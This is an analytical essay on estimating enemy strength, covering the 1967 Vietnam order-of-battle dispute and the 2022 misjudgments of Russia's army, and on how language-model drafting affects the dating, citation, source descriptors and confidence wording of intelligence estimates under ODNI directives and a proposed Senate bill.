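In 1967 the CIA and the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon under General William Westmoreland, disagreed by about 200,000 people over the size of the enemy in Vietnam. They disagreed even though the Americans had captured documents, prisoners, agents and radio intercepts. Differences in access to information explain little of the gap. In *Why CIA Analysts Were Doubtful About Vietnam*, the CIA acknowledges that its analysts had no special data that other parts of the government lacked, although they used intercepted radio signals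 more than MACV did.

The two sides agreed on the enemy's regular combat troops but disagreed about everyone else. *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, an earlier estimate from the same year, put the regular troops at about 121,000, with 55,000 in North Vietnamese units and 66,000 in the Viet Cong, the communist forces raised in the south.

In February 1967 officials from all the agencies met in Honolulu to standardize the count. According to *MACV*, a U.S. Army official history (Cosmas, 2006), they defined the enemy's strength as the sum of four groups: combat units, administrative service units, irregulars and political cadre (the organizers who ran the communist movement). They then divided the irregulars into three subgroups.

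- **Guerrillas** were armed, full-time fighters based in villages and hamlets.
- **Self-defense forces** were elderly men, women, youths and children in areas the Viet Cong controlled. They planted booby traps, built fortifications and gathered intelligence, sometimes under duress.
- **Secret self-defense forces** lived in areas the government controlled and did espionage, propaganda and sabotage.

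Few of these people wore uniforms or belonged to units that an analyst could identify, so the usual way of counting did not work. Analysts took a figure from a captured document, often for a single province or a few villages, multiplied it by the number of provinces or villages in the country, and then adjusted for casualties and desertions. In an invented example, lists from ten villages average 50 members, and the analyst applies that average to 2,000 villages to get a total of 100,000. If those ten villages were unusually loyal and the true average is 30, the total should be 60,000.

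In May 1967 General Joseph McChristian, MACV's intelligence chief, finished a study in which he counted 185,300 irregulars: 60,750 guerrillas, 101,150 people in the self-defense forces and 23,400 in the secret self-defense forces. The old figure, from the South Vietnamese, was about 112,000. He also raised the estimate of political cadre from about 40,000 to 88,000. Together the changes would have raised MACV's total for enemy strength from about 300,000 to nearly 420,000.

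The total depends heavily on who belongs in it, even if every one of McChristian's numbers is right.

| Who counts as part of the enemy force | Total |
|---|---|
| All four groups agreed in Honolulu | nearly 420,000 |
| The same, without the political cadre | about 330,000 |
| The same, without the political cadre or either self-defense group | about 205,000 |

Reasonable arguments supported the smallest total. In April, before McChristian finished his study, a team from the Defense Intelligence Agency had recommended leaving out the self-defense forces and the political cadre. McChristian himself wrote that among the irregulars only the guerrillas were "a real military threat", because the others lacked weapons and training.

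The CIA's analysts preferred to count an "insurgency base" that included paramilitary and political groups as well as military units, because booby traps killed Americans regardless of who had planted them. The CIA's station in Saigon also pointed out that uniformed, full-time allied troops did much of the same work as the paramilitary and political groups, so comparing the two armies without those groups was misleading.

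Which count is better depends on what it will be used for. An officer who wants to know how many battalions could attack Saigon can leave out a grandmother who digs bunkers, but one who has to clear and hold her village needs to include her. More captured documents might have shown how many such people there were, but could not have settled whether to count them as soldiers.

Much of the argument was about publicity. The Johnson administration was telling the public that the enemy was growing weaker. By McChristian's account, when he brought Westmoreland the new figures, the general said they would create "a political bombshell" in Washington and refused to send them on. That September George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, led a joint team from the intelligence agencies in talks with MACV in Saigon. He cabled home that MACV's officers appeared to be under orders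 not to go above 300,000. A CIA history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, adds that the head of MACV's order-of-battle section had privately told a CIA analyst in July that he, too, believed the figure was 500,000. Carver nevertheless gave way after three days of quarreling and agreed to put no number on the self-defense forces.

Scholars still argue about what caused the dispute. James Wirtz, a political scientist, attributed it to differing definitions of an enemy combatant. The historian Edwin Moïse calls that explanation a misunderstanding and holds that superiors pressed intelligence officers to keep the numbers down. Later admissions by several of those officers support Moïse's account of the motive. The definitions still mattered, because even a completely honest command would have had to choose one, and the choice gave MACV a respectable way to reach the number it wanted.

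The agencies issued their joint estimate on 13 November 1967. One archive lists it as *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), though its subject is communist strength in the south. The estimate put the regular forces at 118,000 and the guerrillas at 70,000 to 90,000, or at most 208,000 in all. The agencies left out the political cadre because its functions were "not primarily military". They wrote that current evidence did not allow them to estimate the self-defense forces with any confidence. The only figure they gave for those forces, about 150,000, came from documents on early 1966 and was more than a year and a half old.

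That answer was honest about the evidence, but it had a bad effect. The numbers appeared in the conclusions at the front, and the warning about the uncounted groups came much later. According to the CIA's history, senior readers came away with the numbers. They saw 208,000 where the July 1966 estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000, and readers can easily treat a group without a figure as zero.

At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, but this did not settle the dispute over enemy strength. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up showed that the lower figures were roughly right. The CIA's history treats the offensive as proof that MACV's figures were badly wrong.

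### What a count leaves out

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western analysts knew a great deal about the Russian army's equipment. Many expected the attack, and predictions of a Russian victory within days were common. American intelligence agencies also expected a quick victory, according to World Politics Review. Russia did not win quickly, and a small literature has since tried to explain why so many people had been so sure it would.

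*A Potemkin Military*, an article from the Washington research institute CEPA, argues that analysts went wrong because they "drew mathematical inference" from the order of battle, the list of Russian units. The invented estimate relies on the same kind of inference when it goes from 94 tanks to an attack within 72 hours.

Much of what the Russians lacked would not have appeared on such a list. *A Brutal Examination* (2022), a journal article written in the first months of the war, describes logistics breakdowns, poor morale, very bad communications and confused command. It names corruption as one of the main causes and says that war exposes cheating that goes unnoticed in peacetime. The CSIS brief *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* adds low combat readiness and poor planning.

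An officer who sells spare parts still has to account for them, and the easiest way is to report that his vehicles are in order. War on the Rocks, an American outlet on military affairs, describes this falsification of reports, which it calls "gun-decking", as a problem inside the Russian forces. Tracing a claim to its source can't detect it, even if every document is released. If an American agency intercepted a genuine report in which a battalion commander stated that all his tanks were running, a checker with full access would find that the draft matched the report, that the report was authentic and that the commander was in an excellent position to know, but the tanks might still not start.

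Russia's leaders had the same difficulty. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023), accurate information did not reach strategic decision-makers, who then acted on bad information and got bad feedback about the results. Even a perfectly placed spy in Moscow could therefore have reported only what those leaders believed, including their errors.

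Cohen and O'Brien (2024) judge the analysts most harshly in *The Russia-Ukraine War*. They say the analysts put too much faith in Russia's military modernization, took Russian control of the air for granted and wrote off Ukraine's chances of resisting. They find the analysts' certainty no less remarkable than their error. That certainty also had consequences, since some people had argued for years against arming Ukraine, saying the war would be over before the weapons could matter.

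Others think this asks too much of forecasters. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a reply in The National Interest, stresses that wars are inherently hard to predict. It adds that Cohen and O'Brien are distinguished military historians but not Russia specialists. A better defense of the analysts is that, according to War on the Rocks, the Russian war plan matched neither Russia's doctrine nor its past exercises and operations, and put no single commander in charge. An analyst could therefore have judged correctly how the army would fight if it followed its own rules and still have been surprised by how it fought.

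If poor maintenance and low morale caused most of the failure, analysts should lower every part of their next estimate of the Russian army. But if the plan caused most of it, the same army could do much better under a sensible one. Two months into the war, CNAS (2022), another Washington institute, similarly separated the failures specific to this conflict from the rest and warned against sweeping conclusions about Russian power.

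Both explanations also benefit from hindsight. Bad morale is easy to find in an army that has just failed, but studies that begin with the failure don't show how many corrupt armies with bad morale have won. The explanations are good reasons to widen the range of a readiness estimate, but they don't provide a new figure.

### What a language model adds

A language model that drafts from such records has the same problems, and the way it works makes some of them worse. If a model's training ended in January 2022, its data would have included years of articles about Russia's modernized army but nothing about how that army fought in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that began the next month. Asked about a Russian brigade and given no documents, the model would probably have repeated the consensus that was about to collapse. A model trained a year later would have had both the earlier confident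 assessments and the later contemptuous ones in its data, with no dependable way to tell which applied to a given unit.

Retrieval brings in newer material, but the model still has to turn reports of different ages into sentences. Given the image from five weeks ago, last week's intercept and the agent's report, it might write:

> The brigade has about 75 working tanks and has received fuel and ammunition.

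The sentence is in the present tense, and the dates have gone. A more careful version would be longer:

> A satellite image from five weeks ago showed 83 tanks. Last week two repair officers mentioned that about eight tanks were waiting for engines. An agent has reported deliveries of fuel and ammunition, but the draft has no date for the deliveries.

The commander asked for a current total, and the second version does not give one. But a checker can use it to work out a range like the one in the table above and to see which report to replace first. Under American sourcing rules, analysts should describe the age of their sources, but a model can do so only if the documents it retrieves still include the dates.

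Recent documents often contain old figures, because people copy figures forward. The CIA's Saigon station complained in 1967 that MACV was still carrying a "ridiculous" figure of 112,760 irregulars, which had not changed for over a year and a half. Every new summary that repeated it had a recent date. Suppose that last Friday a staff officer wrote a weekly summary and copied the 83 tanks into it from the old image report. A search program that favors recent documents would put the summary first. The model would then receive a figure that appeared to be four days old, and an older report that agreed with it, even though nobody had counted the tanks again.

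Changes in the counting rule are just as easy to miss. The Vietnam estimate of July 1966 gave about 300,000 enemy troops and that of November 1967 gave at most 208,000, but the later estimate left out groups that the earlier one had included. The difference therefore shows very little about losses. A model that retrieved both estimates could easily conclude that the enemy had lost about a third of its strength, while quoting both numbers accurately and citing real documents. Human readers at the time made the same mistake, even though they had the explanation of the new categories in front of them.

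The usual ways of grading retrieval systems would catch few of these errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard measures. Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the search's top results, and precision is the share of those results that are relevant. If the store holds four reports on the brigade's strength, and the search returns five documents, including three of those reports, recall is three quarters and precision is three fifths. Testers then measure faithfulness by checking whether the retrieved passages support each claim in the answer, often using a second model that judges whether one text follows from another.

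None of these measures accounts for the age of the evidence unless the testers build it in. The five-week-old image report is about the right brigade, so it counts as relevant. "The brigade has 83 tanks" appears to follow from a passage that reports 83 tanks, so a judging model could well pass it as faithful. A system could therefore get full marks for recall, precision and faithfulness and still give the commander an outdated estimate of the enemy force. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats avoiding outdated information as a separate requirement. It also notes that these systems are harder to evaluate than a model on its own, because both the search and the writing affect the answer.

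*HoH* (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that measures how outdated information affects retrieval-augmented generation. The simplest such test would give a model an old report and a new one with different figures and check which figure it used. That would not be enough for capability estimates, because a model that always trusted the newest document would pass but get Friday's summary wrong. A useful test would also need cases where the newest document repeats an old count, where two reports count different groups of people, and where no report answers the question. In the last case, the right answer for the brigade would be that nobody has timed its move from barracks to attack. A grader would have to mark "within 72 hours" as wrong even if it later proved true.

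The S-2 can apply a cruder check that needs no benchmark. For each number in the draft, she can find out when someone last observed what it describes, and use that date instead of the document's. The tanks were last observed five weeks ago, no matter how many newer papers repeat the figure.

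## Sourcing standards and what a citation proves to a reader who cannot open it

American intelligence analysts have to show their sources, and the rules are public. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, sets nine tradecraft standards. Under the first, an analyst should identify the sources and methods behind each judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, including how the source got the information, why he shared it, how old it is and whether the enemy could have planted it.

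ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) gives sourcing two main purposes. It should help readers judge the evidence and let them find and retrieve the reports. A reader who can't open the reports gets only the first benefit, and has to trust the writer's description of the evidence.

### What the analyst has to write down

Under Directive 206, citations are numbered endnotes. The analyst adds one whenever the text names a source, and whenever a judgment, an estimate or a confidence level depends on one. For the invented brigade, the endnote behind the agent's report might read:

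> Agent report 0417, Defense Intelligence Agency, issued 2 May, Secret, originator-controlled. The source saw the fuel arrive but heard about the ammunition from someone else. He exaggerated a report last year.

The first sentence identifies the report by the agency that produced it, an identifier, a date and a classification. It normally includes the title too, though the analyst may leave it out if it is too sensitive. The last two sentences are the source descriptor, a short note on what affects the quality or credibility of one source. The descriptor can go in the main text instead, which ODNI prefers.

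The endnote gives the date the source was issued, which may be long after anyone saw the fuel. Under ODNI's standard, the descriptor should cover any large gap between the date of the information and the date of publication. If the draft cites the satellite image through a newer document, the descriptor needs to note that gap.

An analyst must take the descriptor of a secret source from the source document, and if she changes it substantially, she must say so and explain why. She may write her own descriptor for public material that no intelligence agency has already reported. This difference makes sense because the people who handle an agent know things about him that the analyst does not.

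The endnote should also cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a form fit for analysis. If Friday's staff summary copied the 83 tanks from an image report, the analyst should cite the image report, but she need not cite the raw image, which most readers couldn't interpret. This rule does more than any other to prevent an old figure from being given a new date, but it only works if whoever wrote the summary recorded where the 83 came from.

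A reader who opens a cited report should also be able to see why the analyst cited it, and if the reason isn't obvious, the analyst has to explain it in the text. Neither the image nor the intercept contains the figure of 70 to 80 working tanks, so the draft should show the subtraction and state the assumption about the eight broken tanks.

Finally, there is the source summary statement, a note on the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources taken together. It should cover which sources matter most to the main judgments and where they support or contradict each other. For the brigade it might be:

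> The tank count depends mainly on one image, now five weeks old. The intercept concerns repairs and does not confirm the total. The information on supplies comes from one agent, who got part of it secondhand. We have no reporting on how quickly this brigade can attack.

An allied officer who can open none of the reports would learn more from those four sentences than from the endnotes. Yet ODNI requires the endnotes, which are mostly useful to people who have access, and only "strongly" encourages the summary statements that would help everyone else.

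### When the sourcing is missing

Even the compulsory parts have exceptions, and several of them apply in just the situations a military checker is likely to be in.

| Situation | What Directive 206 allows |
|---|---|
| A full endnote would be more highly classified than the text | The writer may drop elements, as long as an authorized reader could still find the source |
| An agency makes a downgraded or sanitized copy | The agency should keep the sourcing but may alter it or, if necessary, remove it |
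| The product includes a tearline | The endnotes go before the tearline, so someone who receives only the tearline may get none |
| The agency releases the product to the public | The agency removes the sourcing |
| A crisis, or a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation | The agency may send the product first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days |
| A type of product consistently cannot comply | The agency may ask ODNI for an exemption |

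The allied officer is likely to have a downgraded copy, in which an endnote may have been cut to a bare identifier. ODNI expressly permits this for one kind of identifier, which is unclassified and releasable. He can't learn anything about the brigade from the identifier alone, but he can give it to an American colleague with the right access, who could look up the report and tell him whether it supports the sentence.

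The 30-day rule is the most awkward one for the S-2. She has an estimate that the enemy could attack within 72 hours, but the rule allows the endnotes to arrive up to 30 days later. The exception made sense when an analyst had to type every endnote by hand while a commander waited. It makes less sense for a draft produced by retrieval-augmented generation, because the system selects the source passages before the model starts writing and can attach a list of them without extra time. A human reviewer may still need some of the 30 days to check that the passages support the sentences.

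ODNI also requires agencies to keep a record, normally for at least a year, of any cited source that could disappear or change, such as a web posting, phone call or chat transcript. ODNI presumably meant chats between people, but a language model's answer can disappear or change just as easily. An analyst who relies on one would be wise to keep the prompt, the answer and the list of retrieved passages. Even with that record, citing the answer itself would be far from citing the most original source.

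Directive 206 provides for separate standards for sources that don't fit the standard endnote. In 2024, ODNI issued one of these, Standard 206-01, on citing open-source intelligence and publicly or commercially available information. It covers the regional news item about the brigade's exercise.

### Is a staff estimate covered?

Directive 206 often doesn't cover estimates of enemy forces. It applies to a product if the analytic part of an intelligence agency wrote it, the agency reviewed it and sent it to outside readers, and the agency has put that type of product on a central list. A Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of the enemy army could easily qualify, and so could a database, since ODNI names databases among the possible products. An estimate that a brigade S-2 writes for her own commander probably does not, because she works for a combat unit and her reader is in the same unit.

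The exception for unit-level operations shows that ODNI expected at least some field products to be on the list. The Army also tells its analysts, in the 2020 manual *Intelligence Analysis*, that their conclusions should adhere to analytic standards such as those in Directive 203. This guidance on how to think and write doesn't make a staff estimate a listed product with compulsory endnotes.

ODNI's Directive 203 also leaves room for judgment, since analysts apply its standards to suit the product's purpose, deadline and customers. A one-line entry in a planner's table can't carry a page of source notes. A checker should therefore find out who produced an estimate before drawing any conclusion from missing endnotes. Their absence is a warning sign in a national assessment, unless one of the exceptions applies, but it may be normal in a brigade's own estimate, where the checker can ask the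 S-2 who wrote it.

### Four questions about one endnote

A citation bears on four questions, though people tend to treat it as a single reassurance. Answering one does little to answer the others.

| Question | What a reader without access can find out | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report exist? | Sometimes, from a catalog search | The producing agency's records |
| Does it support this sentence? | No, unless a tearline or a quotation covers the point | Reading the report |
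| Is it reliable? | Only what the descriptor reveals | The source's record and other evidence |
| Is it independent of the other reports? | Almost never | Knowing who or what stands behind each report |

The easiest thing to check about a citation is that the report exists. An S-2 with discovery rights can search for report 0417, though an empty result may only mean that the agency has exempted the report from searches.

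Readers who cannot open a report have a harder time checking whether it supports a claim, because a real report on the right brigade may still not contain that claim. The S-2 could ask a cleared colleague to read report 0417 and answer only whether it mentions ammunition.

The endnote helps the reader judge reliability if its descriptor is accurate. The descriptor above would lead any careful reader to trust what the report says about fuel more than what it says about ammunition. That may be enough for a decision, even though the reader has never seen the report.

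Endnotes can mislead a reader about whether sources are independent. She can sometimes prove that two citations are not independent, for instance when they have the same identifier, but she can hardly ever prove that they are. Two reports with different numbers and dates can trace back to the same person, as Curveball's did. A source summary statement may mention which sources confirm one another, but its author needs to have known who those sources were.

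### Two reports, or one report twice

The error from misjudging whether two reports are independent can be calculated. Suppose both reports state that the brigade has received fuel, and that the S-2 considered this as likely as not before reading them. Each report is 70 percent reliable, meaning that a report of this kind states that fuel has arrived 70 percent of the time when it has, and 30 percent of the time when it has not.

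The first report changes the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70 percent. If the second report is independent, it multiplies the odds by 7:3 again, giving 49:9, or 49 out of 58, which is about 84 percent. If the second report only repeats what the railhead clerk told the first collector, the odds stay at 7:3 and the probability at 70 percent. The repetition may show that nobody misheard the clerk, but it is no further evidence of fuel.

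The gap widens as the citations pile up.

| Reports announcing fuel | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

A sentence with five endnotes can be nearly certain or only slightly more than two-thirds likely to be true, and it looks the same on the page either way.

Usually the S-2 won't know whether two reports share a source. If she thinks there is an even chance that they do, the probability that fuel has arrived is about 75 percent, slightly below the 77 percent midpoint between 70 and 84. If fuel has arrived, both reports will be correct 70 percent of the time when they share a source and 49 percent of the time when they don't, an average of 59.5 percent. If no fuel has arrived, both will be wrong 30 percent of the time when they share a source and 9 percent of the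 time when they don't, an average of 19.5 percent. Dividing 59.5 by the sum of 59.5 and 19.5 gives 75 percent.

The answer is below the midpoint because reports that share a source agree more often. Once the S-2 sees that the two reports agree, the chance that they share a source rises from 50 to about 63 percent. Close agreement, particularly on odd details, should make her more confident about the fuel but also somewhat more suspicious that the reports have a common origin.

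The 70 percent figure is invented, and nobody assigns such numbers to real agents. The example also assumes that two separate sources make independent mistakes. Two honest clerks would both be wrong if they saw the same empty fuel wagons, parked there to deceive them.

### How a machine draft gets its citations wrong

A language model with no documents can make up an endnote as easily as a tank count, with a plausible agency, number and date that match no real report. Only a reader with access to the reports can tell the invented identifier from a real one, which would take about a minute.

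In a retrieval system, developers can prevent most invented report numbers by having ordinary software copy the identifier from the stored record. The model then chooses among documents but never types a report number, so every endnote refers to a real document. A real report can still be attached to the wrong claim, and that error is harder to spot.

The invented estimate gives both the tank count and the 72 hours in a single sentence. If a model put four endnotes after the final period, they would seem to support the whole sentence, though none of the four reports addresses the time needed to attack. Under ODNI's third tradecraft standard, the writer should separate reported facts from assumptions and state any assumption that fills an important gap. A draft that met this standard would leave the 72 hours without an endnote and call the figure an assumption. An S-2 should therefore ask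 for an endnote after each claim, even in the middle of a sentence, so that any claim without a source stands out.

Descriptors can go wrong through nothing worse than tidy editing. Here is the one from the agent's report again:

> The source saw the fuel arrive but heard about the ammunition from someone else. He exaggerated a report last year.

A model asked to keep the draft short might turn it into this:

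> A source with direct access reported the delivery of fuel and ammunition.

Each word has some basis in the original descriptor, since the agent had direct access to the fuel. But the mentions of hearsay and exaggeration are gone, so the claim about ammunition now looks as reliable as the one about fuel. The change is clearly substantial, and under Directive 206 the writer should have flagged and explained it. A model that routinely shortens text may not do so. The easiest protection is to have software paste in the descriptor unchanged, though this will make some sentences clumsy.

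Retrieval can also cause a model to break the rule on original sources. If the search returns Friday's summary and not the image report, the model cites the summary. To comply, the system would have to follow the summary's endnotes to the image report and retrieve that too. If the same clerk's story is in three summaries, the model may cite all three and write that "multiple reports" confirm the fuel. The reader will then make the mistake in the table above and have no way to notice it.

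### What has been measured in the open

The published measurements of citation accuracy come from unclassified fields such as news, medicine and cyber security. They give a rough idea of how citations fail but are a poor guide to how often this would happen on a classified network.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested whether AI search tools could identify a source. They gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, since an ordinary web search found the original near the top of its results. The tools still got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Some answers had invented or broken links, and others linked to a republished copy instead of the original article, which the "most original source" rule is meant to prevent.

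A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 800 medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

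Those two figures suggest that the errors come in clusters. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17 percent of the time, but more than half of the answers were fully supported. So an S-2 who finds one bad citation in a draft has good reason to distrust the others.

The study closest to intelligence work comes from Microsoft's threat-research operation. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the tasks that the operation's analysts do when they turn public articles into reports on hackers. The models sorted incoming articles, searched for related material and drafted parts of the report. Experts graded the narrative parts for accuracy and proper source attribution, along with relevance, completeness, clarity and coherence. The models wrote coherent accounts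 of how an attack had happened, but they were poor at matching the attackers' behavior to a standard list of techniques. Chen and colleagues conclude that such work still needs outside reference databases and human experts. The weakness in matching is relevant here because an enemy estimate also requires a drafter to go from scattered observations to a recognized category, such as a brigade ready to attack.

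All three studies used models that are now old. Two of the four in the Microsoft study were GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the other two were models trained further on threat reports. Current models may well do better, and they would not run into broken links in a store of classified reports. But such reports are terse and repeat each other, and few people are in a position to notice a mistake and complain.

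Low error rates can still cause trouble in a long document. If 5 percent of citations were bad and the errors were independent, an estimate with 20 endnotes would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation. The S-2 needs to know whether a bad citation supports the sentence her commander will act on, and she can't learn that from an average error rate.

### Grading a draft against the standards

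A reviewer could also check the whole product against Directive 203. ODNI requires every agency to grade its own products this way. It also runs its own review across the agencies and sends the findings to Congress. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" are supposed to compare drafts with the standards too. All this assumes that two competent graders would give the same draft roughly the same mark.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Better Together*. Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on Directive 203 to grade 64 reports about made-up intelligence problems. Although the raters were trained and had practiced together, their individual marks agreed poorly. Agreement became good to excellent when the researchers averaged the marks of several raters. They recommend at least three raters per product and expect real products to be harder to grade.

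A standard formula shows why averaging helps. Let r be the reliability of one grader, meaning the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between reports and not from the graders. The reliability of the average of k graders is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one grader has a reliability of 0.4 (an invented figure), three graders have a combined reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Fifteen would reach 0.91.

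The formula works only if the graders make separate mistakes. Three officers from different backgrounds may do so, but three runs of the same language model probably won't, because the model is likely to overlook the same things each time. This is another form of the shared-source problem. An agency that replaced its three human graders with three copies of a model could get very consistent marks just because the copies make the same mistakes. Anyone who wants to use a model as a grader should first compare its marks with those of a human panel on drafts that contain planted errors, such as an omitted caveat or a misplaced endnote.

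Chen and colleagues sensibly had a model judge whether a newly found web page added information to an article, a fairly mechanical comparison, and left the narratives to human experts.

### Does compliance make an estimate true?

Even reliable grading would not show whether products with high marks are right more often. A draft about the invented brigade could have perfect endnotes, faithful descriptors and a frank summary statement and still count ten inflatable decoys among the 83 tanks. An S-2 who has watched the brigade for six years could be correct without any endnotes. ODNI makes accuracy its eighth tradecraft standard, separate from sourcing, and under it analysts shouldn't avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

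Reformers complain that the standards have become a formality. On this view, analysts learn to include a paragraph on alternatives and a line on source quality because a reviewer will look for them, but their reasoning doesn't change. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) made a related argument in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, warning that blaming agencies for each failure in turn rewards symbolic reform over real change. They wanted agencies to score the accuracy of their forecasts and use the scores to find out whether their training and incentives work.

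Language models strengthen the complaint because they can produce a correctly formatted endnote, a balanced descriptor and a sober summary statement in seconds. When a person had to write these, their presence was at least weak evidence that somebody had opened the reports. A machine-drafted estimate can include all three even if nobody has opened the reports.

The case for sourcing standards is that they can expose weak support before anyone knows how things turned out. Before the Iraq war, readers would have learned from a proper summary statement how much depended on Curveball, though not that he was lying.

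Tetlock and Mellers' remedy depends on having outcomes to score, which capability estimates seldom provide. An agency could score some parts, such as the tank count, when a better photograph arrives. For much of the rest, it can grade only the quality of the evidence and reasoning. I think the defenders have the better case here, provided that the grader opens a sample of the cited reports. The reformers' criticisms are fully justified when a review only checks that endnotes are present.

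### The Senate's attempt to make it law

Directive 203 is an executive-branch policy that a Director of National Intelligence can rewrite. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would put most of the directive's content into law. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as codifying the directive.

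Section 603 covers any product that an intelligence agency publishes using more than one type of intelligence, including full assessments and situation updates. The bill would change the rule that analysts "should" identify their sources and describe those sources' quality to "shall". Directors could add to the standards but couldn't contradict or get around them.

The new element for readers is a compulsory section in each product explaining the tradecraft behind it. Analysts would have to cover five matters there:

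- the sources and their quality
- the uncertainties
- the line between evidence, assumptions and judgments
- the alternatives considered
- any change from earlier judgments

This comes close to requiring a source summary statement, which would help readers who can't open the endnotes. Products of fewer than 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief are exempt. The one-sentence estimate of the invented brigade would therefore be exempt if an agency sent it out alone. Officers in the field often get short warnings like this, and they are the easiest thing for a model to produce in large numbers.

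Agencies would also have to develop ways to measure how well they follow the standards, and use the results to evaluate individual analysts. Single raters agreed poorly in the study by Marcoci and colleagues, so an analyst's career shouldn't depend on one grader's marks. Measurement could also encourage the formality that the reformers dislike, since analysts will write whatever scores well.

The bill leaves the details of source descriptors to the Director's guidance, so Directive 206 and its exceptions could remain largely unchanged. Section 603 contains nothing about machine-drafted text. Elsewhere, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require the agencies' chief AI officer to review how they label intelligence that AI has generated or altered, and would require labels on AI output used in lethal targeting. An estimate of what a brigade can do would normally fall under the review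 but not the labeling requirement.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. The latest action listed on LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) in early September was the committee's written report of 5 August. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) summarizes that version and covers AI funding, oversight and open sources but not analytic standards, so section 603 may depend on the Senate's negotiators.

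Congress seldom passes an intelligence bill on its own. It passed the fiscal 2026 bill as part of that year's defense authorization act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the committee's earlier list shows the same for fiscal 2025. This year's defense bill is late. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed that month to open debate on its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress has not passed the defense bill by 3 January 2027, it will expire and the new Congress will have to start again.

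## Likelihood and confidence in a machine-drafted judgment

The invented brigade estimate ends with the words "moderate confidence". An allied officer who can't open any of the reports behind it will probably rely on those words more than anyone else. They have a narrower meaning in American intelligence than he may think, and if a language model produced them only because they are common in such estimates, they may carry no information.

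### Two kinds of uncertainty

ODNI's Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood, the chance that an event or development will occur, from analytic confidence, the analyst's confidence in the basis for her judgment. That confidence may depend on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well she understands the topic.

A deck of cards shows the difference, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) explain in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. The chance of drawing a black card is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but the reasoning behind both figures is equally reliable. A judgment about an enemy brigade can be likely and poorly founded:

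> The brigade can probably attack within 72 hours. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has timed the brigade's move from barracks to attack.

It can also be unlikely and well founded:

> The brigade is unlikely to be able to cross the river this week. We have high confidence in this judgment because this morning's images show the brigade's bridging vehicles in pieces and two independent agents report a wait for parts.

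An officer who treats confidence as another measure of probability will misread both judgments. He may dismiss the 72-hour warning, even though its writer thinks the brigade is more likely than not to have the capability, and he may take "high confidence" to mean that the river crossing is coming.

ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers, who had asked what the agencies meant by sentences that contained both, according to a 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government school for intelligence staff. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief to use separate statements, and the rule entered Directive 203 in 2015. The DIA had tried a stricter system in 1976, with a percentage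 for the probability of a judgment and a letter for confidence in the sources, but dropped it.

The invented estimate obeys the rule only because it gives no likelihood. Its drafter states flatly that the brigade "is able to attack", so the reader learns how well founded the claim is supposed to be but not how likely it is. Software could easily flag a sentence that breaks the rule, but noticing that a draft leaves out the likelihood takes more thought.

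Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate in practice because the same evidence affects both. The National Intelligence University's paper gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical pairing. Yet Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, gave President George W. Bush a very similar judgment in 2007. By Hayden's account, analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons program, but they could not find the program's other parts, so he offered the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, and Israel bombed it later that year.

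Hayden's pairing makes sense if confidence means how much evidence an analyst has about the particular case. An analyst with little such evidence can still be nearly certain from general knowledge, just as a doctor can be nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running any tests. The pairing is close to a contradiction if confidence means how sure she is of the probability itself. ODNI's directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so a reader can't tell from the label which meaning the writer intended.

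### American and British scales

American analysts must express likelihood with terms from two sets of seven, and each term covers a range of percentages. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

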